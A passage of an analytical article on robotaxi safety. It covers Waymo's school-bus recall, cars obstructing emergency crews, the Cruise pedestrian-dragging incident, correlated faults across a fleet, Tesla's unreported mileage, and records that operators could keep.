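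Waymo can simulate flooded streets, so flooding was a known hazard in the sense of ISO 21448. Knowing about the hazard isn't enough if the car can't judge how deep the water is. It isn't clear whether the three cars that entered a construction zone before California's freeway ban were running the recalled software or the corrected version, so their case doesn't show whether the fix worked.

Robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews for years. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road to Safety* reports that San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases of interference in 2023. Cars stopped in front of fire stations, ran over hoses and stood still at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. Streetsblog reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other first responders.

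The worst case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect her underneath. The software then followed its standard response to a collision and pulled the car over, dragging her 20 feet.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after almost any collision, but here it made the injuries worse because the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. An assessor who checked only whether the car reached the side of the road would have counted the manoeuvre as a success until the final stop.

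### One fault in every car

Waymo's recall report gives the share of vehicles with the school-bus defect as 100%. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for an earlier recall in May 2025, gives the same figure for 1,212 vehicles. A software release can put the same fault in every car in a fleet, whereas one human driver's bad habit doesn't spread to other drivers within weeks.

An average failure rate doesn't show this difference. In an imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars that operate around the clock, each car might stall in traffic once in 10,000 hours on average. If the stalls are independent, the city has about seven a day, and recovery crews can clear them. If one shared fault causes them all, the whole fleet stops at once about every 14 months, and the stalled cars could block ambulances all over the city.

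Something like this happened on a smaller scale in Wuhan, China, where a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget. An unfamiliar scene can cause the same kind of failure if many cars encounter it at the same time, as in the San Francisco blackout.

Shared software also lets a company fix a fault across its fleet quickly, if it has found the right cause. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than any campaign could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

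A company can limit the damage by giving a new release to a few cars first, which works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. Waymo links 12 citations to the school-bus defect, all within about seven weeks. If 5% of the fleet had run the release for four weeks beforehand, we would expect about 0.34 citations from those cars and about a 70% chance of seeing none.

Expansion adds to the problem. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo is deploying cars to 15 US cities and that the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for. Waymo's hub gives mileage for five areas, about 89% of it from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. None of the cities it covers gets much snow, so its crash averages provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

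### Tesla's missing denominator

Tesla's robotaxis recorded more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, Engadget reports. Such comparisons are hard to check because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage or which miles were driverless. According to IIHS, only Waymo publishes these figures.

Without the mileage, a crash count can't show whether robotaxis crash more often than human drivers. Suppose a company reports 15 crashes. That is 15 per million miles if its cars drove 1 million miles, but 1.5 if they drove 10 million. Human drivers had about 4 per million miles by the IIHS definition, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Even with the mileage, someone would have to remove the minor scrapes that human drivers don't report, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. That requires the written description of each crash,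 and Tesla withheld the descriptions of its early robotaxi crashes as confidential.

Tesla also began its service with an employee on board who could stop the car. Crashes the employee prevented don't appear in the record, so those miles aren't equivalent to Waymo's.

Many more miles come from privately owned Teslas using the company's driver assistance software, which a person must supervise. School Transportation News reports that NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations by this software covers nearly 2.9 million vehicles and over 8,000 potential incidents. These cases can show which situations the software handles badly, but not how often an unsupervised robotaxi would fail, because that depends on how many of those mistakes a person would have corrected.

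### Lives saved now, or harms left out

Waymo estimated that its cars prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were covering over 4 million miles a week. If that is right, delaying expansion until every rare situation is solved would also lead to injuries. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. Commenting on the IIHS study, the head of an association of state highway safety officials similarly asked people to avoid "overreactions caused by a single viral video", according to Smart Cities Dive.

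The estimate assumes that Waymo's trips replace human driving, though some passengers might otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so the fleet still reduces total injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving.

Critics object that crash averages leave out much of the harm. Streetsblog mentions cars that pass school buses or block bike lanes and emergency crews. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in any crash statistic. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation that found Waymo's and Zoox's cars had injured dozens of test drivers in one year, with sprains and whiplash from sudden stops. Waymo's hub leaves out these injuries because it covers only driving without a human driver, and most of them may not have involved a collision.

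The school-bus violations show why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that none of the incidents involved a collision, so they add nothing to the crash figures. Even on the pessimistic assumption that each of the 24 violations had a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a child, they would add about a quarter of an expected injury, compared with 841 injury crashes avoided.

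Waymo clearly has the better argument at present on total injuries. But the added risk falls on children getting off a bus, who gain little from the service, and a safety case has to show that each serious hazard is under control. Blocking emergency crews could do more harm, and nobody has measured that harm well enough to subtract it from the benefit.

Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says the December recall did not fully fix the problem. An IIHS study supports Waymo's main claim, but IIHS limits its praise to cars operating "on a limited scale" and warns that the current data system can't track a large expansion.

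### Records an operator should keep

In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, one up-to-date record per crash and standard codes for injuries and damage. It also wanted companies to stop redacting whole descriptions and to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. IIHS had discarded a quarter of the crash records it examined, because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving or there was no crash. Of the rest, 78% were less serious than the crashes people typically report.

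These changes would make crash rates easier to compare. To settle the dispute about rare situations, an operator also needs records of events in which nothing collided:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Miles by city, weather, time of day and software version | Whether a new release or a new city has raised the failure rate |
| Every encounter with a stopped school bus, dead traffic light, flooded road, construction zone or emergency scene, including those that went well | The chance of failure per encounter |
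| Traffic violations and near misses without contact | Dangers that haven't yet injured anyone |
| How long each stopped car blocked a lane or an emergency vehicle | Harm that crash statistics leave out |
| Each remote request, with the answer, the delay and whether the answer was right | Whether remote help is accurate, and whether there is enough of it when many cars ask at once |
| Injuries without a crash, including those of test drivers | The cost of sudden braking |
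| For each fix, the cause it addresses, when each car received it and every later recurrence | Whether the fix worked and whether another cause remains |

Suppose these records showed that Waymo's cars met 40,000 stopped school buses in Austin in a year and illegally passed 20 of them, or one in 2,000. The district's cameras could provide the rate for human drivers if someone also counted the drivers who stopped. If people illegally passed one bus in 500, Waymo would be right that its cars do better. The records might also show that most of the 20 violations happened in a few hundred encounters before sunrise. Waymo could then keep its cars away from bus routes at that time until it found the cause.

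An operator should also give the original sensor recordings of every serious event to someone outside the company. According to FreightWaves, Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company later admitted filing a false report. A researcher using only those reports would have counted a collision with a pedestrian but missed the fallback that injured her further.
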